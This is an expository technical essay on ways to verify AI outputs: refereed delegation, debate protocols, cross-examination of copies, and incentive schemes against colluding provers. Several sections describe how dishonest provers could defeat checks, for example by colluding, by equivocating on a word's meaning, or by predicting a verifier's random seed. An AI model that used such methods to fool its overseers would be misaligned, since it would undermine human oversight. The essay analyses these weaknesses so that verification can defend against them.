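With 32-byte fingerprints, the search takes 1,280 bytes of messages. A program a thousand times as long needs only ten more halvings.

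Suppose A is honest and B lies. Whatever B says about a midpoint, the verifier keeps a stretch where B agrees with A at the start and disagrees at the end. The memory at the start is correct because A is honest and B agrees with A there. When only one step is left, B therefore goes from a correct memory to a wrong one, and the verifier sees the error. B could avoid this only by finding two different memories with the same fingerprint.

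Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. They also give a one-round protocol that needs no hash function, so its guarantee holds even against servers with unlimited computing power. This protocol covers only computations that many processors working in parallel can finish very quickly.

### When neither prover objects

The search begins only if the provers disagree, so if both report the same wrong result, the verifier accepts it. If both lie but report different results, the verifier exposes one of them and may accept the other's wrong result.

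Prior agreement between the provers therefore makes the method fail here, although the eight-clause test tolerates it. Putting the provers in separate rooms would not help, just as it did not help with the two lawyers.

More provers help only if they go wrong independently. If each of three servers is dishonest with probability 10%, independently of the others, all three are dishonest with probability 0.1%. If all three rent machines in one data centre, and an intruder controls it with probability 10%, the probability that all three are dishonest is still 10%. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) name this risk in *Verde* and say that practical use will need many providers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults.

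### Refereed delegation for neural networks

Verde adapts the method of Canetti and colleagues to training and running neural networks. The providers save fingerprints of the network at intervals during training. In a dispute, the verifier finds the first interval in which the fingerprints diverge, and the providers rerun that interval, saving fingerprints more often, until they have isolated one training step. The verifier then compares fingerprints within that step to find the first disputed operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, and computes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the network.

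Arun and colleagues use up to a hundred fingerprints at a time instead of halving the run, because sending them together is faster than exchanging messages many times. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a run of 2²⁰ steps needs five levels of search instead of 20, and the providers repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100 checkpoints, they repeat less than 1.1%, but the checkpoints for a network with eight billion parameters then take up several terabytes.

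Two honest providers must also get bit-for-bit identical results. Computers round after each addition, so 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 can come out as 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair is added first. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and the verifier could mistake the difference for cheating. Verde therefore includes a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of such operations but makes them somewhat slower. The last column below doubles the work for two providers and leaves out fingerprints and disputes.

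| Task | Graphics processor | Extra time due to RepOps | Total work, compared with one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Llama-1B | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 3.2 times |
| Training Llama-1B | A100 (40 GB) | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Training Llama-1B | T4 (16 GB) | 374% | 9.5 times |
| Running Llama-8B | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 4.0 times |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B | A100 (80 GB) | 126% | 4.5 times |

By comparison, Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a cryptographic proof of the same computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes. Such a proof doesn't require an honest provider, and the client avoids this extra work by trusting that one provider is honest. The version of RepOps they tested handles only one graphics processor per provider, while developers train large networks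 on many.

### Debate

Refereed delegation requires the verifier to know exactly which program the provers should have run. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for claims that do not come with such a program. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge, acting as the verifier, decides which has won.

The theorem about debate concerns formulas such as "for every x there is a y such that ...". Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard example of a problem in PSPACE. Prover A claims that the formula is true, and prover B denies it. B chooses a value for each "for every" variable and A chooses one for each "there is" variable, in the order in which the variables appear. The verifier then substitutes these values into the formula and checks the result.

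In the claim "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where each variable is either true or false, B has to choose x first, so A picks the opposite value for y and wins. In the false claim "there is a y that differs from every x", A has to choose first, so B wins by repeating A's value. In general, the prover defending the correct side has a winning reply to everything the other might do. With 100 variables, the verifier follows 100 choices and evaluates the formula once, although there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values.

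Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula. Conversely, a computer can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length by trying the lines of play one at a time, storing only the current one. Debate between players with unlimited computing power can therefore settle exactly the claims in PSPACE.

A single prover can also prove any claim in PSPACE, but only by turning the claim into a polynomial. In a debate, the verifier only has to evaluate the final position, so a person can do this by judgement.

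Debate assumes that each debater wants to win and plays perfectly, but it doesn't need to assume that either is honest. If B wants A to win, B can answer A's false claim about y by choosing the opposite value. The verifier then finds that x and y differ and accepts the claim.

### How much the verifier has to read

The verifier can judge a debate without reading all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the verifier must read when the debaters have unlimited computing power.

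Suppose the answer is the output of a circuit with 2²⁰ logic gates. A writes down the value of every gate, which takes more than a million bits, and B names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the gate's 20-bit number and A's values for the gate and its two inputs, a total of 23 bits. For a circuit with s gates, the verifier reads log₂ s + 3 bits.

The same device works for any debate with a polynomial-time verifier. A writes out the computation that the verifier would have done on the full debate, and B points to a faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a verifier can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly by reading on the order of log n bits of the debate. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a fixed advice string for each input length. A verifier that reads so few bits cannot decide any problem outside this class.

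The verifier can't do much better. Each bit it reads is 0 or 1, so there are at most two positions it could read next. If it reads ℓ bits, its verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ positions. So if the correct answer depends on all n bits of the input, the verifier must read at least log₂ n bits.

These theorems require that the debater with the right answer can force a win and does so. In the circuit example, if B stays silent, the verifier has only A's claims about a million gates to rely on.

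### Private questions

In the debates described so far, each debater hears everything. In a refereed game, the verifier may also question each prover in private. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that this privacy lets the verifier settle more claims with rival provers, provided the game has many rounds.

| Rules | Claims that rival provers can settle |
|---|---|
| Public messages, polynomially many rounds | PSPACE |
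| Private messages, one round | PSPACE |
| Private messages, polynomially many rounds | EXP |

*Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* attributes the result for EXP to two papers. Feige and Kilian gave a protocol for all of EXP using the arithmetic behind IP = PSPACE, and Koller and Megiddo proved that such games can decide only problems in EXP. When moves are hidden, a prover may have to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so trying one line of play after another no longer shows who wins. A computer can still find the best random strategies by linear programming, but the linear program has exponentially many variables. *Class Description*, an online entry on refereed games, adds that the EXP upper bound relativises, while the equality with EXP does not.

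With opposed provers, the verifier can decide only problems in EXP. Isolated provers on the same side can prove any true claim in NEXP, so they are more powerful if EXP and NEXP differ. But opposed provers let the verifier determine whether a claim is true or false, while nobody knows a general way for isolated provers on the same side to show that a claim in NEXP is false.

### Flaws that nobody can find

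Debaters with unlimited computing power can always find a flaw in a false argument, but real debaters may fail to find one even when they know it exists. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. B can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime, but can refute A only by naming an interval that contains a factor. Nobody knows a fast way to find one, so B has to guess and A will probably win.

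Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras had avoided the problem in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate. Debater A writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Debater B reads it and points to a wrong step, and the person judges only that step. An honest debater can always win without much more computing than the argument itself requires. The protocol doesn't need to assume that one prover is honest, because it relies on B wanting to win and being able to check every step. The drawback is that both debaters have to work through the whole argument, which might have a million steps, even though the person judges only one.

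### Letting the challenger estimate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the argument short by giving B an easier task. A splits the claim into subclaims, and B estimates how likely each one is to be true. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim. A gains reward in proportion to B's error if A named the right direction, and loses reward if the error goes the other way.

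Suppose A offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. B gives each a 90% chance of being true. If A picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so on average it gains nothing. A can expect to gain only if it knows something about the subclaims that isn't reflected in B's estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy A uses, B can find estimates that A cannot tell from the truth on average. B needs computing power comparable to A's, multiplied by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the claim has to be split into only a few subclaims at a time.

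An honest A needs a stable argument, meaning that if every subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be correct has a ρ of 100. Honest provers who have only unstable arguments like this lose, because the verifier can't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

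If A is honest and has a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer, it earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. A dishonest A earns close to nothing. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/256, so the margin is thin. To keep its own error to a tenth of that, B needs a strategy whose size includes a factor of about 6.5 million.

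Here the honest prover is replaced by a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A chooses a strategy first and B then chooses its best reply. The theorem guarantees that A is right on almost all questions, averaged over those used in training, but not that A is right on any particular question. An earlier version had an error in its definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected.

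### Sampling the evidence

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) removed both limitations for the same class of stable arguments. A splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. B checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and A loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ. Otherwise B draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it. At the lowest level, a person judges whether A's answer is right.

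Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers are sound and support it, and A says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so A has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If B checks one of the 66 at random, B finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If A had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and B would find it with probability only 1/50. The limit on sensitivity rules out arguments that depend this heavily on a single paper.

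For arguments other than a majority vote, B uses linear programming to choose the probability of drawing each subclaim. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and the weights in every set of changed answers that would reverse the conclusion must add up to at least 1. B minimizes the total weight, and this minimum is the sensitivity ρ. B then draws subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If A's conclusion is wrong, A's wrong answers form one of these sets, so B draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

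If A's original answer is wrong, A therefore loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ over d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1/64, and 293 repetitions bring the chance of missing a false claim below 1%. A person makes one judgement per repetition, or 293 in total, whereas checking every paper at every level would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do fundamentally better. If every part of a three-level argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, the verifier needs at least 63 judgements for an error of 1%, no matter how B and the verifier choose them. The proof assumes that all the questions at the lowest level are different.

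Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every claim. B only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims and draw from them at random, without knowing which are false. If that dependence is as simple as a majority vote, the verifier can do B's part itself. The protocol then has only one prover, so collusion is impossible. This does not help with delicate arguments, where B would have to know where the flaw is.

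### Paying provers to betray each other

When the verifier does need rival provers, it can try to create the rivalry with money. Dong and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2017 for a client who hires two cloud providers. It uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold deposits and pay them out by fixed rules.

Suppose each provider charges a fee of 100, spends 60 on the computation, and puts down a deposit of 200. If their answers match, both receive their fee and get their deposit back. If they differ, a trusted third party reruns the computation at a cost of 80. The liar loses its deposit, which covers that cost, and the remaining 120 goes to the honest provider. The table gives each provider's profit, with A's first.

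| | B is honest | B gives the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 40, 40 | 160, −200 |
| A gives the agreed wrong answer | −200, 160 | 100, 100 |

The providers would earn more if both lied than if both were honest, because they would save the cost of computing. But if B lies, A can raise its profit from 100 to 160 by betraying B. If B is honest, A earns 40 by being honest and loses 200 by lying. Honesty therefore pays better in both cases, as long as the deposit exceeds the cost of computing plus the cost of the third party, here 140. If the third party could search for the first disputed step instead of rerunning the whole computation, a deposit a little over 60 would be enough.

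Side payments can undo this. The providers sign their own contract, in which each deposits another 100 and forfeits it to the other if it departs from the agreed answer. Betrayal now earns A only 60, compared with 100 for going along with the lie. A smart contract enforces the deal, so neither provider has to trust the other.

Dong and colleagues respond with a third contract, which rewards a provider for informing the client. The informer still submits the agreed wrong answer under the main contract, so it keeps its side deposit, but it also gives the client the correct answer. The client then calls in the third party, covers the informer's losses and pays it the same reward as before, so informing again pays 160. A provider that expects its partner to inform has no reason to propose a deal.

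This reply assumes that the two providers keep their profits separate. If one company owns both, it considers only their combined profit, which is 200 if both lie, 80 if both are honest and −40 if one betrays the other. Payments between the two don't change these totals, so the company has both lie.

In the multi-prover rational proofs of Chen, McCauley and Singh, the provers cooperate to earn as much as possible in total. For a claim in NEXP, the verifier first asks the provers whether it is true. If they say it is false, the verifier pays them 1/2. If they say it is true, the verifier tests them as in an ordinary multi-prover proof and pays 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. With a soundness error of 1/3, provers who claim that a false statement is true earn at most 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 they would get for answering honestly. Provers who deny a true statement earn 1/2, when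 they could have earned 1 by proving it.

Isolated provers can thus show that a claim in NEXP is false, as long as they care only about the payment. Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, more elaborate payments let two such provers establish claims beyond NEXP in three rounds. Side payments between the provers make no difference, because they leave the total unchanged. But the test inside the protocol still depends on isolation, and an outsider who gains from a wrong verdict could bribe the provers. In this example a lie may cost the provers as little as 1/6, so any larger bribe would be enough.

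## Cross-examining copies when the answer rests on human judgement

A debate ends with a small question that a person can answer by judgement. The proof that two isolated provers can handle every problem in NEXP has no step where a person could use judgement, because the verifier has to rewrite the whole claim as a polynomial.

### Questions that a judge cannot answer

Suppose the claim is "no input of 100 bits makes this chatbot give an answer that the reviewer would call dangerous". A computer can generate the chatbot's answers, but only the reviewer can say which ones are dangerous. The reviewer is therefore an oracle, meaning that everyone can ask for the reviewer's judgements but can't break them down into logical steps.

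In the sum-check for the three-variable formula, the verifier ended by computing h(20, 50, 7) modulo 101, which it could do because it had a formula for h. If h is instead the reviewer's verdict on a three-bit input, the reviewer can judge the input 0, 1, 1, but there is no input 20, 50, 7 to judge. One multilinear polynomial matches all eight verdicts and has a value at that point, but the value depends on all eight, and with 100 bits the verifier would need 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts. The verifier can't rely on the provers for the value either, because nothing forces their answer to agree with the reviewer's verdicts.

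A cleverer protocol would not help. Suppose the provers can convince the verifier that no input is dangerous when this is true. Now change the reviewer's verdict on one input, so that the claim becomes false, and have the provers behave as before. The verifier can notice the change only if it asks the reviewer about that input. If it asks a million questions, there is some input that it asks about with probability below 10⁻²⁴. When the changed verdict is on that input, the verifier accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one. The argument works for any number of provers on the same side, isolated or not. Both IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP therefore fail when everyone has access to a random oracle.

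A prover with the opposite interest removes the obstacle. It names the dangerous input, and the verifier asks the reviewer about that one.

### The relativisation heuristic

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite a rule of thumb from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Debate meets this condition because the verifier can ask a person to judge the final position.

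The team states several limits on its rule. It has not defined exactly what counts as a result that fails to relativise, and it would welcome a counterexample, because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule applies only where the verifier is something like a human judge. If a program can check the answer, algebraic methods can be used again. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice. An oracle that everybody can consult represents human judgement and its limits, but not the limits of a machine's own intuition, which require a second oracle to model.

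The team pairs three classes with what a verifier needs to reach them:

| Class | If the result need not relativise | If it must relativise |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers on the same side who cannot communicate | Two competing provers, whom the verifier and the opponent can question as oracles |
| RE | Two provers on the same side who share entangled particles | Two competing provers who can share pointers into a table of any size |

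The pointers in the last row were Paul Christiano's idea. A prover commits to a two-dimensional table, such as a record of a program's run with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. The provers and the verifier can pass each other pointers to cells and move a pointer to a neighbouring cell in a way the verifier can check. The table may be so large that nobody could write out a cell's position. The team calls the pointer row silly, since no real computer has unlimited memory.

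The method in the NEXP row is closer to something people could build. It is based on a proposal that Beth Barnes and Christiano published in 2020 after trying out debate on human experts.

### One word with two meanings

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI had pairs of experts debate problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, with one expert defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest expert dodged questions and steered attention elsewhere. The team then aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It made the debaters split their arguments into subclaims and debate them one at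 a time.

This brought out another way to cheat. Suppose debater A claims there are five primes up to 10. There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A supports the claim with two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. A lists 2, 3 and 5 if B challenges the first subclaim, and 5 and 7 if B challenges the second.

| Where A counts the number 5 | "Three primes between 0 and 5" | "Two primes between 5 and 10" | Do the subclaims add up to five primes? |
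|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the lower range | true | false | yes |
| Only in the upper range | false | true | yes |
| In both ranges | true | true | no, because 5 counts twice |
| In neither range | false | false | no, because 5 is missing |

Every reading has a flaw, but A picks one only after it knows which part B has challenged. Here B could ask what "between" means. Explaining harder concepts would take more text than the judge has time to read. The experts had about 250 characters. In a debate about a floating iceberg, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the water pushed aside by the ice alone or by the ice and the air inside it.

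Barnes and Christiano therefore let B cross-examine copies of A:

1. A states its argument, and the system saves A at that point.
2. B puts a question to one or more copies started from the saved point. The copies see neither the rest of the debate nor one another's answers.
3. B uses the answers to decide which part of the argument to challenge.
4. If A later contradicts a copy, B quotes the copy to the judge.

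In the example, B asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and a copy replies that it means more than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so B challenges the claim that there are two. The questioning takes place outside the debate, and the judge spends no time on it unless B quotes from it.

The iceberg debate works the same way. A wants to show that water spills over the rim as air escapes from the ice, and says the iceberg's displacement increases. If the copies say "iceberg" means the ice alone, the increase doesn't imply that total displacement goes up. If they say it means the ice and air together, the statement is false, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If they refuse to answer, B can rephrase the question and show the judge that A is being evasive. Barnes and Christiano found the method promising in several examples like this, though they thought some mixture of evasion and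 inconsistency might still defeat it.

### A computation too large to show the judge

The same trick with ambiguity works on a much larger scale. Suppose A gives a wrong result for a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and whose memory is larger than the whole debate transcript. Halving the disputed stretch, as in refereed delegation, would isolate a single step after 100 rounds, but A can only describe the memory's contents loosely. A fingerprint from a hash tree would commit a debater with limited computing power to exact contents, but a debater with unlimited computing power can find two memories with the same fingerprint.

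One vague description does little harm. If the memory at the start and at the end is exact, B can compute the true midpoint from the start, look for a bit where it differs from the midpoint A needs, and ask about that bit. But after another halving or two, the descriptions of the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Among the exact states that fit the midpoint's description, exponentially many may follow from some reading of the start and exponentially many others may lead to some reading of the end, even though no state does both. A can then defend whichever half B challenges, and B cannot prove A wrong with a polynomial number of questions.

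Cross-examination removes this freedom. B can ask a copy of A, saved at the start of the debate, for bit 12 of the memory after step 2⁶⁰. The copy has no record of which stretch the debate has reached, so its answer can depend only on the question. A's most likely answers to all such questions form a fixed table with a row for every step. Nobody writes the table down, but it binds A just as the list of values binds a prover in the eight-clause test.

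The table's top row must match the program's input and its bottom row must match A's wrong result, or B can quote the mismatch. So two neighbouring rows somewhere in the table break the program's rules. If B can predict the copies' answers, it knows where this happens and steers the halving to that step. A must then state the few bits that the step uses. If A gives the bits in its table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If A changes a bit, B asks several copies about it. Each copy gives the answer in the table with probability above 1/2, so the chance that ten copies all agree with A's new answer is less than one in a thousand.

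### From PSPACE to NEXP

A program like this is deterministic, so the example only shows that debate with cross-examination reaches EXP. For NEXP, let A claim that an exponentially long formula is satisfiable. Each copy of A now answers a question about the value of a single variable, and the copies' answers again form one fixed table. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the table violates at least one clause. B names that clause, and the judge asks three copies of A for the values of its three variables. If the formula is satisfiable, an honest A chooses one satisfying table before the system saves A's state, so B has no violated clause to name.

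The judge reads three bits and a clause. It doesn't need the polynomials of Babai and colleagues, because B points to the error, even if it is the only one among 2³⁰⁰ clauses. Every question uses only zeros and ones, so deciding whether a clause belongs to the formula may involve a human verdict, and the result relativises.

Opposed provers whom the verifier questions in private could settle only claims in EXP, but that limit applies to provers who remember earlier questions. A copy restored from a saved point doesn't remember them, so A's answers become a fixed table with one answer for each question. NEXP may not be the limit for debates with cross-examination. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which sorts several proposals for training AI systems by complexity class, points out that its proofs give only lower bounds.

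### What the copies and the opponent must be like

As in ordinary debate, B has to try to make A lose. Otherwise B can name a clause that A's table satisfies, and the judge accepts a false claim. Barnes and Christiano tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and to believe whatever both accept. They argue that honesty only has to be the best strategy against every opponent, so a judge's mistakes when both debaters lie don't affect optimal play. But early in training both may well lie, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to lie less.

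The system must also restore the copies to a point before B's challenge. If the copies know which clause B named, they can agree on values that satisfy it, and A wins every time, as the provers in the eight-clause test do when a question leaks.

The most demanding assumption is that B can predict A. Take the eight-clause formula, and suppose A secretly rolls an eight-sided die to choose one of eight lists before the system saves A, so that every copy answers from the same list. Each list breaks a different clause, and B doesn't know which list A chose, so B names the broken clause only one time in eight. With a million clauses and a million such lists, B would succeed one time in a million. B can't discover the list by cross-examination, because there are too many variables to ask about. B then does no better than random checking, which is the same weakness the two-prover test has.

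Barnes and Christiano avoid the problem by assuming that the debaters, as copies of one system, know everything the other knows. B then knows how A would answer any question that A answers consistently, and the probability of each answer when A is inconsistent. But copies with different tasks may not know the same things. If two copies race to solve different puzzles, each will work on its own and learn nothing about the other's, even if it can see both. A debater likewise has more reason to work on its own case than on its opponent's. One reply is to let the debaters share their internal calculations as well as their weights, for example by having one network produce both sides' arguments. That might give B the knowledge it needs, but nobody had shown that it would.

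Even with this knowledge, the game may not settle down. Each debater wants its copies to agree with one another and yet to surprise the opponent, who is also a copy. Barnes and Christiano suspect that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two. The two members of a team follow the same strategy, cannot communicate or share a source of randomness, and forfeit the round if they show different moves. If they each choose at random, they disagree too often, so they do best to settle on one move. The other team then does best to play the move that beats it, the first team has to switch, and the cycle never ends. Training could cycle in the same way.

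Nobody can restore a human debater from a saved copy, so Barnes and Christiano suggested that each debater have a teammate who leaves the room before the debate starts. If A suspects that B has changed a definition to help their argument, B's teammate also defines the term, and A's teammate guesses which definition came from B's teammate. A's team wins if the guess is right. Barnes and Christiano had not tested this version. A team that expects to lose the debate could exploit it by always making the accusation, since even a blind guess is right half the time.

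### One prover and a tolerance for wrong answers

Chen and colleagues look for a method that doesn't need a rival debater, since two debaters may differ in ability or may both lie. They start from a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof system with a single prover relativises for all computations. The chatbot example shows why. If the result depends on every one of a million verdicts, a verifier who checks a few hundred will probably miss a single false verdict that changes the result.

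So Chen and colleagues require the computation to be ε-robust, which means that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A changed answer can also lead the program to ask different questions later. The result must still stay the same when the program recomputes those questions and the oracle answers them correctly, apart from the permitted changes.

Suppose a program puts a million questions to a person and is robust with ε = 1%. Their shortest protocol for this case builds on Kilian's hash tree:

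1. The prover runs the program, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
2. It proves by Kilian's method that the program gives the claimed result if the person's answers are those on the list.
3. The verifier opens 2/ε = 200 random entries and puts those questions to the person.
4. It accepts if the proof is valid and all 200 answers match.

The algebra in step 2 works on the listed answers as ordinary data, not on the person's judgement itself. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss the errors is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If 1% or fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. Using 459 checks lowers the chance of missing the errors to below 1%, even for a billion questions. Because of the hash tree, the guarantee covers only polynomial-time provers.

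Chen and colleagues prove four theorems of this kind. In the table, the soundness error is at most 2^(−σ), and d is the number of levels of questions when questions at one level depend on answers from earlier levels.

| Computation | Dishonest provers covered | Questions the verifier puts to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | all | on the order of σ/ε |
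| Robust, d levels of questions | all | on the order of σd/ε, apart from logarithmic factors |
| Robust, any number of levels | those limited to polynomial time | 2/ε, for an error of at most 1/2 |
| Any polynomial-size computation, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | those limited to polynomial time | 1 |

Without a hash function, the verifier needs another way to stop the prover from changing its list. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the prover can show by an ordinary interactive proof that the questions it reveals are the ones the program would ask. With several levels, later questions depend on human answers, so the prover cannot use this proof. Instead, it sends a checksum of each level at the start. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, which ensures that two different lists close to the same correct list never have the same checksum. Once the prover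 has sent its checksums, it therefore cannot switch between nearly correct lists. But the verifier's other work then includes a term that grows with ε times the total number of questions.

The protocol in the last row needs only a single question because it uses algebra that cannot be used with a human judge. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the program's questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random field element, asks for the value of both polynomials there, and checks with the oracle that the answer fits the question. One check is enough because, as in the sum-check, a random point almost always exposes a false polynomial. But the oracle has to answer at arbitrary field elements. Chen and colleagues have in mind an oracle that is a database, which can be extended to a polynomial in the way Babai and colleagues extended their certificate.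 Somebody trustworthy still has to compute the extended values, and each may depend on every entry in the database.

### Which tasks are robust

For questions put to people, the guarantee therefore depends entirely on robustness. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural condition, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can reverse means little. To make a task more robust, they suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

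Their opening example shows how demanding the condition is. An AI model drafts a long legal contract, and every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 10,000 passages, one changed verdict reverses the result, so ε has to be below 0.01%, and the verifier would have to check more passages than the contract contains. Asking five lawyers about each passage and taking the majority answer doesn't help, because three changed answers out of 50,000, an even smaller share, can then reverse the verdict on one passage. Majority votes protect against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can put all its false answers in one place. If the verifier checks 459 random passages and all are correct, it can be 99% confident that at most 1% of the contract's passages are bad, which still leaves room for a hundred bad passages.

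A more lenient rule, such as approving any contract in which at least 90% of the passages are correct, has a related problem. The definition requires robustness on every input, but when exactly 90% of a contract's passages are correct, a small change in the judgements could change the verdict. The rule meets the definition only if no contract is near the threshold.

For the strict claim about every passage, an opponent who can find the bad passage and wants to expose it is far more useful, because the judge then has to read only that passage. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols. Their verifier also needs a description of the whole computation, including which questions go to a person and how the answers combine, and they have no protocol yet for tasks that people cannot describe this way.

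## Neural networks as separated provers

Cross-examination relies on an opponent to find the flaw in a prover's answers. The older two-prover proof has no opponent, so its guarantee depends on keeping the provers from communicating. Copies of one network are an obvious choice of provers, because anyone who can run the network once can run it twice. The copies have identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so questioning both might seem pointless.

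### What copies may share

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. A program uses random numbers to pick one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The answer therefore depends on the model's weights, the text so far and the random numbers. Computers usually generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two runs with the same seed use the same sequence.

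Shared weights are a form of prior agreement, because each copy can work out how the other would reply to any given question. A shared seed also gives the copies the same random bits. The rules allow both, since the soundness error already covers the best joint plan with any number of shared random bits. Two isolated copies therefore cannot pass the eight-clause test with probability above 23/24, whatever training did to their weights and whether or not the network tries to deceive.

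Honest copies need to agree on which satisfying assignment to use. Suppose the verifier drops "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or not z" from the eight-clause formula. Only two assignments, all true and all false, satisfy the other six clauses. If each copy chooses between them with its own random numbers, the choices differ half the time, and then B's value contradicts A's whichever variable the verifier picks. The copies would fail half the rounds even though their claim is true. A shared seed may not help, since the copies receive different questions and can use the same random number for different choices. It is safer to have one run write an assignment before the questioning and to start both copies from that text.

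### Questions that a copy can guess

Because each copy knows the other's plan, the verifier's protection comes entirely from questions that are hard to predict.

A verifier may do badly if it lets a language model choose the questions. Suppose the model is meant to pick one of the three variables uniformly at random but picks x 90% of the time, and y and z 5% of the time each. When A receives the bad clause, it leaves x alone and changes y. The verifier then catches the provers with probability 1/8 × 1/20 = 1/160 per round instead of 1/24, and needs 735 rounds instead of 109 to bring the error below 1%. The provers can exploit this bias without communicating, and they will probably have learned it if they trained against the same verifier.

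If the verifier's random number generator has a short seed, one prover can learn to predict the other's questions. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each fixes the whole sequence of questions. Suppose A knows which generator the verifier uses. Each clause A receives rules out about seven eighths of the remaining seeds, so after 15 rounds A can try every seed on a computer and will almost certainly find that only one fits. From then on, A knows which variable B will be asked about and always changes a different one. The provers then only have to pass the first 15 rounds, which they do with probability (23/24)¹⁵, or about 53%. Their overall chance of passing stays close to that even over a million rounds. The verifier can prevent this by using a physical source of random numbers, or a cryptographic generator that has a much longer seed and that the provers cannot break.

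### A network as a fixed table

Suppose the program always picks the most probable token, and the verifier starts a new run for each question with the same introductory text and no record of earlier questions. The answer to each question is then fixed before the verifier asks it, so the network behaves like the oracle in Fortnow and colleagues' theorem, and the verifier doesn't need a second prover.

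In the eight-clause test, the verifier would pick a random clause and ask three fresh runs for the values of x, y and z. As with a hash tree, 35 random picks bring the error below 1%. Unlike a hash tree, this method doesn't require anyone to write out the table, so it would also work when the table consists of a network's replies to every possible question.

Picking tokens at random does not weaken the guarantee, provided that each run draws its own random numbers. The runs then answer from a table whose entries are chosen independently at random, and no random table does better on average than the best fixed one. However, random choices may cause separate runs of an honest network to give inconsistent answers. Even without random choices, small rounding differences between processors can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the network picks.

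The wording of the questions also matters. If the verifier always asks "What is the value of x?", the network has one answer for x. If it asks "What is the value of x in clause 8?", the network can give x a different value in each clause and so satisfy them all. A verifier that phrases its questions freely can reveal the clause by accident, for example by asking about x more suspiciously when the clause looks hard to satisfy.

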